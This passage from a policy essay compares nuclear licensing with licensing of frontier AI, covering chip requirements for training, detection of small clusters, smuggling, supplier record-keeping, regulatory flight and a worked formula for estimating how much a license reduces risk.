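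Training a frontier AI model leaves no radioactive trace, but it takes a great many chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that an Nvidia H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion operations a second and reaches 30 percent of that in practice, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need:

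10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 43,000 chips

A single server with eight chips would take about 1,300 years to do the training. *Certified Safe* (2024) considers secret training the least worrying way for a company to evade an approval system, because only a few data centers could host it. The paper also relied on a federal requirement that those data centers report their location and capacity. President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order behind that requirement in 2025, so an American licensing system would need to restore something like it.

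Small experiments are harder to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the innovations used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable." Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Still, licensing could make unlicensed frontier training suspect but do little about the research that makes such training cheaper.

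American licensing would also have little effect abroad. The 140,000 smuggled chips that CNAS (2025) estimated for 2024 could handle three of these 90-day training runs at once, if all were H100s working in large clusters. A satellite might spot the buildings, but running the chips in China without an American license would not break Chinese law, and American inspectors could not go in.

### Keeping records and reporting odd orders

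Licensing can also require suppliers to check their customers, keep records and report orders that make no sense. Two American vendors accepted GAO's forged licenses without calling the regulator, while a foreign vendor called and was not fooled.

Sastry and colleagues discuss two similar measures for AI: an international registry of AI chips, and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. The chip industry is well suited to such measures because it has few suppliers. According to Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but a single company dominates some steps in making chips. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022, so a registry could leave out almost every phone, car and home computer.

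Uranium is easier to account for than chips in one way, because inspectors can compare how much enters an enrichment plant with how much leaves, as Acton explains. Inspectors can also count chips, provided nobody has replaced them with replicas, but a chip looks the same whether it trained a dangerous model or a harmless one. Records would therefore have to cover how customers used the chips as well as where the chips were.

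Employees often notice an odd order before anyone else, but like Daniel Geiges in South Africa, they may fear for their jobs and pensions. Scher suggests rewarding people who report secret AI projects, modeled on an American program for financial crime. That program pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward would have given Geiges some compensation if he had lost his pension. A license could also protect informants from dismissal, a protection Frits Veerman lacked when he reported Khan.

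### Could licensing drive work out of sight?

Controls can lead people to hide what they are doing, as European export rules did with Pakistan's buyers. Sastry and colleagues expect similar "regulatory flight" in AI. They say that customers may prefer data centers that cannot monitor them, and that chip restrictions encourage China to build a supply chain without American companies.

Refusing a license can also push a technology abroad. Acton asks whether the Australian owner of Silex would have tried to take its process to another country if the United States had refused to license the plant. AI developers could move more easily than a nuclear company because they can rent computing power abroad. A small developer could also avoid licensing by publishing its model's weights before the law took effect, or by keeping each project just under the licensing threshold.

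The largest developers have too much invested in the United States to leave easily, and a foreign subsidiary would still need American chips. They would also lose many of their staff if they went underground. Scher informally estimates that an outright ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The estimate is speculative, as Scher says, and it assumes an international agreement with credible enforcement. A national license would have a much weaker effect on people outside it, but Scher is right that most researchers would not risk prison for their work.

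A licensed company may also hide its problems, as Davis-Besse's owner did. An AI developer that expects to lose its license over an incident will be tempted to do the same. Regulators can reduce that temptation by treating prompt reports leniently and punishing concealment, though that means tolerating some failures they would rather punish.

The risk that licensing drives companies abroad is probably greater for AI than for nuclear power, mainly among medium-sized developers. It would be greatest if licensing were slow or unpredictable and another country with plenty of chips required no license.

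### How alike are the technologies?

Much of the debate is about whether advanced chips can play the same role in AI control that enriched uranium and plutonium play in nuclear control. The table compares the technologies on the points that matter most for licensing.

| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium; 6 to 59 makers of each listed dual-use item | Advanced chips; one dominant company at some steps of production |
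| Cost of copying | A design still needs a plant, which costs at least a few hundred million dollars | Copying weights costs almost nothing; running them takes far less computing power than training did |
| Visibility of facilities | Reactors are obvious; centrifuge plants are easy to hide, but their material leaves traces | Data centers for frontier training are hard to hide; small clusters are not |
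| Number of users | 71 states and Taiwan have significant amounts of nuclear material | ChatGPT alone reached 100 million users within months |
| Role of states | Governments developed the technology and own many of the plants | Companies lead; governments are customers and regulators |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and the article argues that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise says the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated.

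Supporters of chip controls accept most of these facts but still see an opportunity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to any state that does not comply with IAEA safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists real parallels: nuclear material and advanced chips both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, come from a concentrated supply chain and can be counted. It also concedes that chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive, and that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps.

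The critics sometimes make nuclear control sound easier than it was. Acton estimates that about 110 states can make at least some of the dual-use components in nuclear facilities, and Kemp considers secret centrifuge programs "enormously difficult" to detect. Governments have managed nuclear technology for decades even though its inputs were less scarce and its plants less visible than critics suggest when they contrast it with AI. If controls on uranium were worth having despite their gaps, gaps alone are a poor reason to reject controls on chips.

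The ease of copying a trained model is a much stronger objection. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues observe that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. A centrifuge plant produces metal that someone has to guard, carry and use up, while a training run produces a file. Sastry and colleagues admit that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. The weapon designs that survived on the Khan network's computers were dangerous, but a buyer still needed uranium and a plant. Anyone with published weights can skip training, which is the expensive step. One group of researchers needed only $200 and a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published.

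Another disagreement concerns the line between peaceful and harmful uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that this line is sharp for nuclear technology but not for AI, since the same AI system can help design a drug or a nerve agent. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that most nuclear crises were about where the line lay, and that governments drew it through negotiation. Röhrlich is right about enrichment, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But Klyman and Piliero still have a point, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and no comparable measurement distinguishes a model that helps design drugs from one that helps design chemical weapons.

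Licensing works better on companies than on governments, and companies build most notable AI models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They see this as an obstacle, because so many firms have a reason to look for loopholes. But an American developer can lose its market, whereas Pakistan's government was never going to revoke Khan's permission on behalf of other countries. The advantage would shrink if governments took over the most advanced projects.

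In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner draws the most useful distinction in this dispute, between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Few organizations can afford to train the best current model, so chip controls can influence which ones do, but matching an existing model keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Governments would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

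On this view, controlling chips, like controlling centrifuges, can help limit who reaches the frontier, but it works poorly for keeping a known capability away from criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan draw a similar conclusion about misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that governments would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, and that a single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the effort. They would rather spend the money on making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to attack. Toner agrees that defenses matter most but supports modest delays because defenders can use the time.

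### How much could a license reduce the risk?

A simple formula shows why people who agree about nuclear history can disagree about AI licensing:

overall reduction in risk = c × r + (1 − c) × s

Here c is the licensed sector's share of the total risk, r is the proportion by which licensing cuts risk inside that sector, and s is the proportion by which it cuts risk outside it. The three indirect effects (better security, suspicion of unlicensed work and suppliers' records) can all raise s.

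Suppose a license halves the risk from licensed developers (r = 0.5) and reduces the risk from everyone else by a tenth (s = 0.1). These numbers are invented. If licensed developers account for 80 percent of the risk, the overall reduction is:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, or 42 percent

If they account for only 20 percent, it is:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18 percent

The same license, equally well enforced, does less than half as much good in the second case. The table shows the results when the other numbers also change.

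| Assumption | c | r | s | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most risk inside the licensed sector | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 42% |
| Most risk outside | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Most risk outside, much stricter license | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 26% |
| Most risk outside, stronger indirect effects | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 34% |
| Most risk outside, license drives work into hiding | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2% |

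When most of the risk lies outside, making the license much stricter (raising r from 0.5 to 0.9) adds 8 percentage points, while raising s from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 16. A regulator would then do better to work on security and suppliers' records than to add tests for companies that already comply. If the license pushes risky work elsewhere, s becomes negative and can cancel nearly all the benefit.

Supporters and critics of licensing disagree less about r than about c and s. Few critics deny that a regulator could make OpenAI or Google more careful. They mostly argue that the dangerous users will be elsewhere, which is a claim about c, and that a license will not affect those users, which is a claim about s. Nobody has measured c or s for AI, and the two are not fully independent, because a license that drives developers abroad also changes how much of the risk remains inside the licensing system.

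The value of c also depends on the risk. For reactor accidents in the United States, it is close to 1 because every power reactor has a license. For the spread of centrifuges, it was low, although the original theft took place at a government-approved contractor. In AI, c is probably high for accidents during the training and testing of frontier models, since few organizations do that work. It is much lower for crimes people can commit with a downloaded model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody else can detect misuse or enforce the model's safeguards.

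For a new capability, c falls as the capability spreads. When only a few licensed companies can build a model that finds serious software flaws, they account for most of the risk, including the risk that someone steals the model. Once a similar model is available for download, c is lower. With the invented numbers, a drop in c from 0.8 to 0.2 would cut the benefit of the same license from 42 percent to 18 percent. Toner calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer." At the current gap between closed and open-weight models, defenders would usually have less than a year to use it.
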